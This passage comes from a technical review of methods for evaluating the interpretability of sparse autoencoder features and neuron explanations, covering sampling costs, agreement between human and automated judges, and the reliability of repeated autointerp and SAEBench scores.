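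*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the costs. Having one person rate one image costs $0.004, so having three people label all 50,000 test images would cost $600 per explanation. A small random sample would be cheaper, but if the concept appears in one image out of 1,000, a sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing no example of it.

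Their first technique is *importance sampling*. They show raters the informative images more often, then give those images less weight in the calculation to compensate:

correlation ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ / qᵢ) × aᵢ × cᵢ

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activity on image i and cᵢ is the raters' label, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of choosing the image is pᵢ under uniform sampling and qᵢ under the new scheme. An image made 50 times as likely to appear counts for one fiftieth as much, which corrects for the uneven selection. Ideally, the scheme would favour images for which aᵢ × cᵢ is large, whether positive or negative, but the raters have not labelled the images yet. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use labels predicted by SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. If these predictions miss some kind of image that matters, raters will seldom see it, and the few examples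 they see will have very large weights and make the estimate erratic.

The second technique deals with mistakes by the raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time in a small trial. This error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, raters would correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500. A majority vote helps but ignores how rare the concept is, so Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. If the prior is 1% and two raters both report the concept, the probability that it is present is only 31%. If SigLIP's estimate sets the prior at 50%, the same two ratings raise the probability to 98%.

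In the 2026 paper, importance sampling reduces the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, and the Bayesian method reduces the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they lower the cost by a factor of about 40. The 2025 version reported a factor of 150. The study in that version covered five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models, with 90 images per neuron and two raters per image, and cost $720. The expected error in the correlation for a single neuron was still 12% to 16%, which is tolerable in an average over 100 neurons if the errors mostly cancel.

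Part of the saving comes from using SigLIP instead of human judgement. This matters because the winning method, Linear Explanations, also used SigLIP to write its explanations. On one of the two image models, it scored 0.151 against the runner-up's 0.123 when the prior was the same for every image, and 0.238 against 0.186 when the prior came from SigLIP. It led in both cases, but the SigLIP prior nearly doubled its lead.

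### Rare features

None of these techniques helps much with finding a few unusual features in a large dictionary. If a dictionary of N features contains K features of interest, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᴷ

If a dictionary of a million features contains ten of interest, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 50% requires a sample of about 67,000, and raising it to 95% requires about 259,000. A 95% chance of including all ten requires about 995,000, which is nearly the whole dictionary.

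At the 2.35 cents per feature that Chen and colleagues calculated, 259,000 features would cost about $6,100, compared with $23,500 for all one million. Sampling would save about three quarters of the money but would probably find only two or three of the ten.

A sample that contains no features of interest proves little. If none of 1,000 sampled features relates to deception, researchers can be 95% confident only that such features make up less than about 0.3% of the dictionary. In a dictionary of a million features, there could still be almost 3,000 of them.

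Averages hide rare features even when the sample is complete. Suppose the explanations of all ten features of interest score 0 instead of 0.8. The average over a million features falls by 0.000008. A safety researcher would have to look at the individual scores, or select features by their effect on a known behaviour, as Chen and colleagues do.

### Which features the sample represents

The calculations so far assume that every feature in the dictionary is equally likely to be selected. In practice, researchers exclude some features before they sample. SAEBench leaves out dead features, and the pipeline in *Resurrecting the Salmon* uses only features with at least 250 examples in 49 million tokens of medical text. Colin and colleagues take the three features that matter most for a model's prediction on each of 559 images, leaving out any that are active on more than 10% of image patches.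 Each choice is reasonable, but the resulting averages describe different sets of features, and none of them is an average for a whole dictionary.

A study of Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, shows how much the choice of features can matter. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) examines whether features that reappear when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained from a different seed are also easier to interpret. If they are, researchers could save money by judging only these *stable* features. The SAE's dictionary had 2,048 features, and the input was a set of proteins, each a chain of amino acids.

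Each feature was judged with an *intruder test*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received five short stretches of protein with some amino acids highlighted. In four of them, the highlights showed where the feature was active. The fifth came from elsewhere, and its highlights did not reflect the feature's activity. Claude had to find the odd one out without any explanation of the feature. A feature passed if Claude was right at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

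The first comparison found no difference in interpretability between the most stable and the least stable features. Matching the two groups on how often their features were active was a sensible precaution, but it left both groups with very active features, almost none of which had a clear meaning. With so few interpretable features in either group, the test could not show whether stability predicts interpretability. A larger sample of similarly active features would have produced the same null result with more confidence.

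Jedryszek and Crook then drew a broader sample of 150 less active features, from the 20th to the 60th percentile of activity, of which 141 were suitable for testing. This sample did show a relationship between stability and interpretability, though partly because features for single amino acids are both stable and easy to interpret. Nine of the 17 features that counted as stable passed (53%), compared with eight of the other 124 (6.5%). Judging only stable features would therefore have required 4.4 times fewer evaluations for each interpretable feature found, although with so few passes the true factor could be anywhere from 2.2 to 8.5. They acknowledge that they chose this range of activity knowing that stability was likely to help there.

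They knew this from a larger analysis without a language model, in which they compared 12,204 features from 21 layers with 15 labelled biological concepts. The table gives the rate at which stable features matched a concept, divided by the rate for all features in the same band.

| How often the features are active | Advantage of stable features |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.88 times |
| 20th to 60th percentile | 1.97 times |
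| 60th to 80th percentile | 1.08 times, not distinguishable from none |
| Highest fifth | 1.03 times, not distinguishable from none |
| All features | 1.47 times |

Sampling only from the highest fifth would make stability look useless, while sampling from the middle would make it look as if it nearly doubles the yield. The point where the advantage ends also depends on how features are ranked. When Jedryszek and Crook ranked them within each layer instead of across all layers together, the advantage extended up to the 80th percentile. Scoring a separate sample in each band, and weighting the results by the number of features in each, would give a fair overall average and show how much each band contributes to it.

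The share of features that count as interpretable also depends on the pass mark. Of the 141 features, 17 (12%) pass, but 61 (43%) pass under a weaker standard that requires only that the model do significantly better than guessing. A reported share therefore means little unless the standard and the band are given with it.

Filtering by stability would also have removed some of the most interesting features. Five of the 17 features that passed mark places where proteins do specific chemical work. Three respond to sites that bind zinc, one to a lysine at binding sites, and one to a histidine in a motif found in kinase enzymes. The stability filter keeps only the lysine feature. A simpler filter keeps any feature with at least half of its activity on a single type of amino acid. It selects 25 features, including 14 of the 17 that passed and four of these five. Jedryszek and Crook thought of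 this filter after looking at the same panel, so it still needs a test on new features.

Its success may also reflect a limitation of the judge. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted found the intruder in 36.3% of trials, slightly more often than Claude's 34.3%, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. In the 150 trials where the intruder shared its most common amino acid with the other stretches, Claude did no better than guessing. The test therefore mostly detects features for particular amino acids and could easily miss one that depends on the surrounding structure.

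For this dictionary, researchers could judge every feature instead of a sample. Jedryszek and Crook paid $28.76 to judge the 141 features and estimate that judging all 2,048 would cost about $420. That would remove the uncertainty about which bands contain features that pass, but the judge would still rely on amino acids, and the test itself could still be faulty. An early version limited Claude's answers to 16 tokens, and Claude found the intruder only 17% of the time, even for 20 features with known meanings. With 512 tokens, it succeeded 97% of the time. Under the original limit, the whole dictionary would have looked uninterpretable even if they had judged every feature.

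## Comparisons with human judgement

Jedryszek and Crook caught the fault in their test because they had 20 features with known meanings, but in most dictionaries the features' meanings aren't known in advance. Researchers therefore ask people to score some of the same features and calculate how closely the machine's scores agree with theirs. Close agreement is evidence of validity only if the human scores are a good measure of interpretability.

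### Two comparisons from 2024

In work first released in 2024, Paulo and colleagues compared five automated scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. The raters read an explanation next to a passage and chose one of four options, from "not related to the text" to a full description of the tokens' activity. They rated at least five passages per feature and 700 in total. Paulo and colleagues do not say how many raters there were.

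The reported Spearman correlations compare the order of two sets of scores and ignore their exact values. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Two other scores agreed much less. One measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict the text of a passage (0.34), and the other measures how similar the explanation and the passage are in meaning (0.32). With only 81 features, fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance.

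The raters' task also differed from the scorer's, because they judged whether an explanation suited a passage they were shown rather than predicting activity. If all those passages contained active tokens, as the wording of the options suggests, a rater would give full marks to the explanation "the word stop" even if the feature is active on "stop" only after "don't". Like the automated tests, such ratings would be poor at catching overly broad explanations.

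In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) had a machine do the same task that people had done. Their *Machine Interpretability Score* (MIS) applies to units, meaning neurons or channels of an image model. In the human version of the task, a participant sees one set of images that strongly activate a unit and another set that barely activate it, then chooses which of two new images activates the unit strongly. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

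The MIS replaces the participant with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. If E₊ and E₋ are the strongly and weakly activating sets, q₊ and q₋ are the two new images, and s is the average similarity between an image and a set, the probability of a correct choice is

p = σ( k × [ (s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)) − (s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and k is a constant that Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to 5% of the units with human scores. The MIS is the average of p over 20 pairs of new images.

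The human scores came from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), a study of 767 units in nine models with about 30 participants per unit. For single units, the MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with these scores. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82, because 30 right-or-wrong answers give only a rough estimate of how well people understand a unit. If people would be right 80% of the time in the long run, a score from 30 answers is typically off by about 7 percentage points. The correlation was 0.98 for the average scores of whole models, where such errors largely cancel.

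They also used MIS to predict how well people would do on units that had not yet been tested. In each of two models, they picked the 42 such units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 people to do the task. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between, though extreme units are the easiest to tell apart. Zimmermann and colleagues went on to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that human testing on that scale would cost over a billion dollars, compared with about $12,000 for the original nine models.

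### Understanding without naming

A low autointerp score may mean that the feature is confusing or that the explainer summarised it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this problem by leaving out the explanation. They also question whether an interpretable feature's meaning must fit into a short phrase. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't. Someone who sees "simmer" and "boil" marked in several sets of instructions could learn to spot further cases of a feature for heating verbs without finding the right words for it.

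Their first task is the intruder test that Jedryszek and Crook later used for proteins, here with passages of 32 tokens. Four passages activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, has random tokens marked. As before, random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges for 105 features of SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small open language model. With 10 to 20 trials for most features, they found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other passages activated the feature most strongly. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

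Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found only 27% of the intruders, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human scores. People mostly scored higher than the language models, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that the models do not rely on convoluted patterns that people cannot see.

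Agreement also depended on the person. On 40 features with three to five trials each, the two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures may not hold for other people, because both judges had designed the study and having so few trials makes each score very coarse.

The second task, *example embedding*, uses a small embedding model instead of a large language model. The embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and similar passages get similar lists. If a feature is interpretable, a new passage that activates it should be closer to other active passages than to inactive ones, and a new inactive passage should be closer to the inactive ones. The score measures how reliably these comparisons separate active passages from inactive ones.

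In the 2025 version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose used an off-the-shelf embedding model, and the correlation with human intruder scores was 0.48. For the final version, they trained a larger embedding model on the task, which raised the correlation to 0.78. Without that training, the larger model's correlation was 0.42. They took the training examples from about 300 features of another language model, all of which had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. Fuzzing and detection test explanations, so the choice of training data depended on explanations, although the method doesn't use them to score a feature.

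Leaving out explanations did not clearly improve agreement with people. Fuzzing, which depends on a written explanation, had a correlation of 0.77 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.75 for a language model doing the intruder test, which uses no explanation. Detection reached only 0.48. One likely reason is that fuzzing and the intruder test both show the judge marked tokens, while detection does not. Any such correlation therefore partly reflects how similar the method is to the task people did.

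The argument that people can understand a feature without naming it is convincing, since people often recognise things they can't describe. But finding an intruder is weak evidence of understanding, because the intruder comes from text that activates some other feature and so usually differs in obvious ways. If a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't", a judge who thought it responded to every "stop" would still pass easily. A feature without a name is also hard to search for or describe to a colleague. The explanation-free tests are therefore better suited to comparing dictionaries than to finding out what a particular feature does.

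They can still reveal things that a short explanation leaves out. In a variant of the intruder test, all five passages activate the feature, but one at a different strength. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the judge could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating passage among strongly activating ones 51% of the time. It found a strongly activating passage among weakly activating ones only 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features are not simple switches with a single meaning.

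### Human judgement as the standard

Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and accept a language model as judge only if it agrees closely with people. But the value of human evaluation depends on the task people are given. In the two-image task behind the MIS, participants can succeed by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating images include corn, and one of the new images shows corn, the other is probably the right answer.

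Colin and colleagues measured how much this shortcut helps. They repeated the task for two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. If the task measured only understanding, people would have scored 50%, the chance level. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 participants). Both scores are significantly above chance, and the shortcut helped more with ResNet-50.

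In the original study, ResNet-50 looked more interpretable than ViT-B/32, scoring 83% against 80%. Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's baseline from its score and found the opposite order, with ViT-B/32 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above. This reversal is less certain than the difference between the baselines, because each baseline is uncertain by about two points and subtraction is only one way to correct for it. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, and ViT-B/32 about 46. As a share of that possible gain, both models score between 57% and 58%, so ResNet-50 loses its lead under this correction too, but ViT-B/32 does not move ahead.

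The MIS probably has the same flaw, because its formula also compares each new image with the weakly activating set. A machine that uses the same shortcut as people will agree with them closely, so even a correlation of 0.98 is no protection against a flawed task. A better human measure subtracts what people can do without help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines such a measure for explanations:

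utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Colin and colleagues removed the distractor. In one new task, participants see images and heatmaps that show where a feature is active, then click where they expect it to be active in a new image. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues score each description on how well it matches the image regions that activate the feature and how well it agrees with other people's descriptions. The two tasks ranked the six models similarly, which suggests that they measure something more stable than skill at one task.

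Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a feature. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, with an average of 3.68, yet DINOv2 came last of the six models on the clicking task and on agreement between descriptions, and second to last on how well descriptions matched the images. Confidence had a correlation of 0.34 with match and 0.30 with agreement. Average confidence ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68 across the models, so ranking them by confidence means little in itself, but people can clearly feel that they understand a feature when they don't.

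This is a reason to trust people's performance on tasks they can fail more than their opinions about how clear a feature is. The four-option ratings that Paulo and colleagues used are closer to opinions, while the intruder and clicking tasks have answers that researchers can check against the model's activity. Even Colin and colleagues needed a machine to score the descriptions in their study. They used CLIP, which was also one of the six models they were comparing, although the results were similar with six other scoring models.

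People are also not obviously better than language models at writing explanations. Paulo and colleagues scored human-written explanations for 100 features. The median was 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, almost the same as for explanations by Llama 3.1 70B. The human explanations did better on simulation, scoring 0.36 against 0.29.

Whether people should be the standard depends on the purpose. If a researcher wants a correct description of when a feature is active, the standard is the record of its activity, and a machine that predicts this record better than people do is a better judge. Human performance is the standard if the question is whether a doctor or an auditor could understand the feature, and the machine is then a substitute for people.

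### What a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 allows

If a machine's scores have a correlation of 0.65 with human scores, they account for about 42% of the variation in them. The practical meaning is easier to see with pairs. Suppose researchers pick two features at random and ask which one people would find more interpretable. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the machine gives the same answer as people with probability

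½ + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the Pearson correlation. The table applies this formula to the results above, with a small conversion for Spearman correlations.

| Automated score and human measure | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and human intruder scores (Paulo and Belrose) | 0.48 | 66% |
| Detection and human ratings (Paulo and colleagues) | 0.59 | 71% |
| Fuzzing and human ratings (Paulo and colleagues) | 0.69 | 75% |
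| MIS and human scores for single units (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 0.80 | 80% |
| Claude and people on the intruder test (Paulo and Belrose) | 0.83 | 82% |

With a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, the machine puts more than a quarter of pairs of features in the wrong order, compared with half for guessing. Selecting the best features is harder still. At a correlation of 0.65, only about 43% of the features in the machine's top tenth would also be in the top tenth by human scores. Some of these disagreements come from noise in the human scores, but a researcher who relies on one feature's score can't tell which.

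Scoring errors can be large for individual features. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection because it is too vague about the context. Scores can also be too low. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) includes eight features chosen at random from those that had autointerp scores of 0.6 or less but reliably activated on newly written text of the right kind. Most of them looked interpretable to a reader.

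Average machine scores are much safer to rely on than scores for single features. If people would rate one dictionary's features 0.2 standard deviations more interpretable on average than another's, a machine score with a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings would show a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. With 1,000 features from each dictionary, the machine's averages would still be in the right order more than 99% of the time. Because the machine's signal is weaker, researchers would need about 930 features per dictionary for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 390 using human scores.

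The same thing happens when language models judge text. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and language models rated responses for traits such as deference and guardedness. The correlation between people's and language models' ratings of single responses ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, and rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models.

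Correlations also depend on which features researchers choose. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated 40 features chosen to include low, middle and high automated scores, and their ratings correlated at 0.87. That spread makes a high correlation easier to reach than it would be among typical features, and a narrow range makes it harder. In a test for *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5 mini predicted the activity of 30 features and agreed on 97.3% of predictions, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. Most features probably had similar scores, so a few disagreements changed their order. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used explanations to predict activity and were right on 27 of 30 passages. But all the features came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result isn't evidence that features with low scores are hard to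 understand.

Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between dictionaries, because the correlation within each dictionary would stay the same if a machine scored every feature in one dictionary 0.1 too low. In the example with two dictionaries, an error of 0.13 standard deviations in favour of the worse one would completely hide the difference. Elimination caused this kind of uneven error in the two-image task. To detect such an error in an automated score, researchers need to collect human scores for a sample of features from every dictionary they compare and check whether the average gap between human and machine scores is the same in each.

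## Repeated measurement

Agreement with human judgments is evidence that a score measures the right thing, but it doesn't show that a feature would get the same score if researchers repeated the test. If repeated scores differ widely, a single score is a poor guide to that feature, even if the average across the dictionary is sound.

### Scoring the same features again

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), Sinie van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich scored the same SAE features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. They changed:

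- the source of the text, using the Pile (the mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), general web pages, Wikipedia and computer code;
- the draw of examples, with five random sets of ten passages from the 100 that activate each feature most;
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording of the explanation, with three paraphrases of each original.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, giving each feature scores for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity here measures whether the passages that fit the explanation are also the ones where the feature is most active.

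The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how well such repeated scores agree:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance between features comes from lasting differences, such as one feature always scoring higher than another, while variance within features comes from the same feature scoring differently on different occasions. The ICC is close to 1 if three features score about 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 every time, and close to 0 if each of them could get any of those scores on any occasion. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.50 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

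| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of text | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw of examples | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

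In each cell, the value for Pythia comes first and the value for Apertus second.

No score has a reliability as high as 0.50 when the examples are redrawn, although the draw should not matter because all the passages come from the same pool. For detection on Pythia, only 17.8% of the variance reflects lasting differences between features. Suppose the average score is 0.62 and one feature scores 0.72. The best prediction for that feature on another draw is 0.62 + 0.178 × 0.10, or about 0.64, so most of its apparent advantage would disappear.

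Lists of the best features are therefore unstable too. When researchers rank features by detection score, on average fewer than one of the top ten from one draw of passages is also in the top ten from another. When they paraphrase the explanations but keep the same passages, about nine of the ten remain.

Much of this instability probably comes from how short the test is. Detection used ten active and ten inactive passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation of the scores within a draw was also about 0.05, so features typically differed by one or two answers. The average score was only about 0.6, and guessing gives 0.5. A longer test, such as EleutherAI's with 70 passages, should be more reliable, though van der Ben and colleagues did not try one.

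Detection was much more consistent across explainers, at 0.747 and 0.846. Both explainers received the same ten passages, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of drawing different ones. For detection, the choice of passages seems to matter more than which of these two models writes the explanation.

Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed. This is surprising because fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. However, average scores here were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues reported medians of about 0.75. This version of the test may have had too little signal for repeated measurements to agree, so the result is weak evidence against fuzzing in general.

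### Different text, different explanation

A low ICC across sources of text is harder to interpret, because a feature for legal language may correctly score high on legal documents and low on computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that scores also differed between the Pile and general web pages, where specialisation is a less convincing explanation.

An explanation can also change while the score stays fairly stable. The explanations of one Pythia feature were about bacteria and disease on three of the sources, and about computer viruses on code, yet its simulation scores ranged only from 0.69 to 0.88. The feature may well respond to a general idea of infection, but someone who used only medical text would never learn about the computer viruses.

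For one Apertus feature, the explanations from different datasets had almost nothing in common. On the Pile, the explainer described headings and titles; on web pages, the physical properties of objects; on Wikipedia, attributed statements; and on code, assembly language. Simulation scores stayed between 0.68 and 0.82, so anyone who looked only at the scores would think this feature was well understood.

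The source of the text also determines which features researchers can test. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active somewhere in the Pile sample, only 215 were active in the Wikipedia sample. If researchers had required ten active passages per feature, 143 of the 258 would have remained.

### Shifts that affect every feature

The simulation results across draws are even worse than the ICC suggests, but for a different reason. If the draws differed only by chance, the average over 239 Pythia features would move by about 0.02 from one draw to the next. The actual averages were:

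| Draw | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 |

The two models' averages rise and fall together, even though the models have different SAEs and different features. Purity shows a similar pattern. Something about each draw must have affected nearly all features, perhaps because the sampling picked passages from the same ranks in every feature's pool.

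This shared shift explains the negative ICCs, because the formula used for draws treats a shift in every feature's score as disagreement, and a large enough shift pushes the estimate below zero. A negative value therefore doesn't mean that feature rankings reverse from draw to draw. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, with the shift removed, gives ICCs of about 0.12 for simulation on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which are still very poor.

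The shift also changes how to read the study's most striking example, Pythia's feature 2208. All five draws produced nearly the same explanation, that the feature responds to algebraic equations. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729, 0.498, −0.008 and −0.177. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test passages, since the explanation hardly changed. But four of the five scores are within 0.1 of the average for all features in that draw, and only the 0.729 is further away, at 0.46 above the average.

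Feature 13746, which responds to formal and technical writing, is a better example of a feature that varies on its own. Its simulation score was 0.52 below the average in one draw and 0.37 above it in another. The explanations were again similar, so researchers can't detect this kind of instability by comparing them.

### Procedure and SAE design

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from each choice, including the design of the SAE. The results for detection were:

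| Source of variation | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Source of text | 60% | 46% |
| Draw of examples | 20% | 17% |
| Explainer | 11% | 9% |
| Wording | 8% | 13% |
| SAE design | 1% | 15% |

For simulation, the draw accounted for about half the variation and the design for 2% to 3%. The paper concludes that differences between published scores may reflect the procedure more than the SAEs.

This is a good reason not to compare scores from different papers, but a weaker objection to comparisons within one benchmark, because a benchmark such as SAEBench uses the same source of text, explainer and prompt for every SAE. The percentages also depend on which alternatives researchers include, and this study included a drastic change of text, from the Pile to computer code, but only three SAE designs. The shares add up to about 100% without counting lasting differences between features, so they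 don't measure how much of a feature's score comes from the feature itself.

There is also direct evidence that the procedure can create a difference as large as the difference between two SAE designs. On Apertus, a BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.70 on detection, compared with 0.62 for a Matryoshka SAE. But in the experiment on explainers, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.62, with the same source of text and Gemini Flash as the explainer. The two experiments may have used different sets of features.

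### Why averages can still be steady

SAEBench's own scores look far more repeatable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated one of Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B five times with different random seeds. The SAE, which has about 65,000 features, had an average autointerp score of 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over the five runs.

There is no contradiction, because 0.839 is an average over 1,000 features, and errors in single features largely cancel if they are independent. When Chanin used the same 1,000 features every time, which removes the error from sampling features, the standard deviation was 0.002. This is compatible with an error of about 0.06 (0.002 × √1,000) in a single feature's score, or roughly one changed answer among the 14 passages in SAEBench's autointerp test.

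The Apertus results show the same thing within a single study. The average detection score ranged only from 0.599 to 0.604 across the five draws, but the ICC for individual features was 0.071. Someone who saw only the averages would think the test was almost perfectly repeatable.

Errors that affect every feature alike do not cancel in this way, as the simulation scores show. Researchers therefore need to repeat the whole procedure at least a few times to learn whether an average is steady.

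Chanin uses the spread between runs to calculate how large a difference between two SAEs must be before it is unlikely to be noise:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s

Here, s is the standard deviation over five runs, and the formula assumes that researchers evaluate each SAE once. The √2 appears because both scores contain noise. The 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

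| SAEBench test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For autointerp, the threshold is small enough to be useful. An SAE for the same layer with about 16,000 features averaged 0.820, and the difference of 0.019 just exceeds the threshold. Targeted probe perturbation varies much more when 50 features are switched off. Its standard deviation is 23% of its average score, so two SAEs would have to differ by nearly that whole average to exceed the threshold. With 500 features switched off, the standard deviation falls to 2.8% of the average.

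More varied tasks seem to make a test more repeatable. The most repeatable test in the suite was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 tasks. Its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2% of their average.

### Training the SAE again

Evaluating one SAE repeatedly doesn't show whether its design is better than another, because a second training run of the same design could produce a better or worse SAE. To measure this, Chanin trained four closely related variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three different seeds. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used. He evaluated each of the 12 SAEs at several points during training and divided the variation in every metric into three parts:

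share due to variant = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_snapshot)

V_variant is the variance between the averages of the four variants. V_seed is the variance between training runs of the same variant, and V_snapshot is the variance between points within a run.

The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 metrics. Pure noise would reach that level less than once in 1,000 trials. Four of the seven are basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of features that are not dead. The other three are two settings of the newer sparse-probing test and one RAVEL score.

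Autointerp was not among the seven. The variant accounted for 16% of the variation in its scores, the training seed for 11% and the point in training for 72%. Pure noise would give the variant a share above 10% about 2% of the time, so there is some evidence that autointerp detects a difference between the variants. Its rankings of the four variants also agreed fairly well between seeds, with an average correlation of 0.67. But with one training run and one evaluation, a researcher could easily choose the wrong variant.

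These results don't prove the other 27 metrics are faulty. The four variants may be equally good at what those metrics measure, in which case a good metric should not separate them. Part of the variation within a run is real improvement during training, which makes the share due to the variant look smaller. Chanin points out that three seeds are the minimum for this kind of calculation, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

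The metrics agreed more when the SAEs differed more. In another experiment, Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two levels of sparsity. The rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the closely related variants. SAEBench can therefore help identify large differences between designs, but the small improvements through which SAE research often progresses are much harder to detect.

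That experiment also showed a problem that averaging repeated runs cannot fix, because averaging would only measure the misleading trends more precisely. An SAE should generally improve as it trains, but all four SAEs got worse at targeted probe perturbation as training continued when the test switched off 50 or more features. Spurious correlation removal also declined for both BatchTopK SAEs, even at the usual setting of ten features.

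### How many repetitions a feature needs

For someone who wants to understand a particular feature, the obvious remedy is to score it several times and take the average. The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts how reliable that average will be:

R = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one score, such as the ICC, and R is the reliability of the average of m scores. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and equally large each time. Solving it for m gives the number of scores needed:

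m = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

For detection on Pythia, r is 0.178. To reach the usual standard of 0.75, researchers would need about 14 draws per feature (0.75 × 0.822 / (0.178 × 0.25) = 13.9). For Apertus, where r is 0.071, they would need about 40.

Both numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the ICC correspond to 10 to 21 draws for Pythia and 20 to more than 200 for Apertus. Fuzzing was more reliable across draws and would need about 6 draws for Pythia and 16 for Apertus. Repeating the measurement doesn't help if a single score has zero reliability.

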